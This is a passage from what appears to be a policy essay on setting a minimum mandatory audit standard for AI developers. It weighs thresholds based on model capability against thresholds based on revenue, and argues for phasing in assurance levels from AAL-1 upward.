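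Setting the minimum too high also has drawbacks. The 1987 court held that a plant must meet the adequate-protection standard despite any "pleas of poverty", which is harsh but makes sense for a reactor. An equally strict AI rule could drive out small developers whose models pose little danger, and it would use up scarce auditors' time. Whether a developer must undergo the audit should therefore depend mainly on what its model can do. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois is easier to apply, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

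If the minimum is too low, developers may treat it as all they have to provide. The lawyers who opposed lower caps on depositions in 2015 similarly feared that a presumptive limit would become a fixed one. The design reduces this risk by letting auditors ask for more, but above the minimum they would again have to argue that evidence they have not seen would be useful. A developer could resist every such request by citing its clean minimum audit as proof that nothing more was needed.

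The minimum would also have to change quickly. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and the list of required tests could have an expiry date for the same reason. A regulator could start with AAL-1, which auditors can already provide, and add parts of the higher levels once they have worked in pilots. It could not sensibly require AAL-4 today, because no auditor knows how to provide it.
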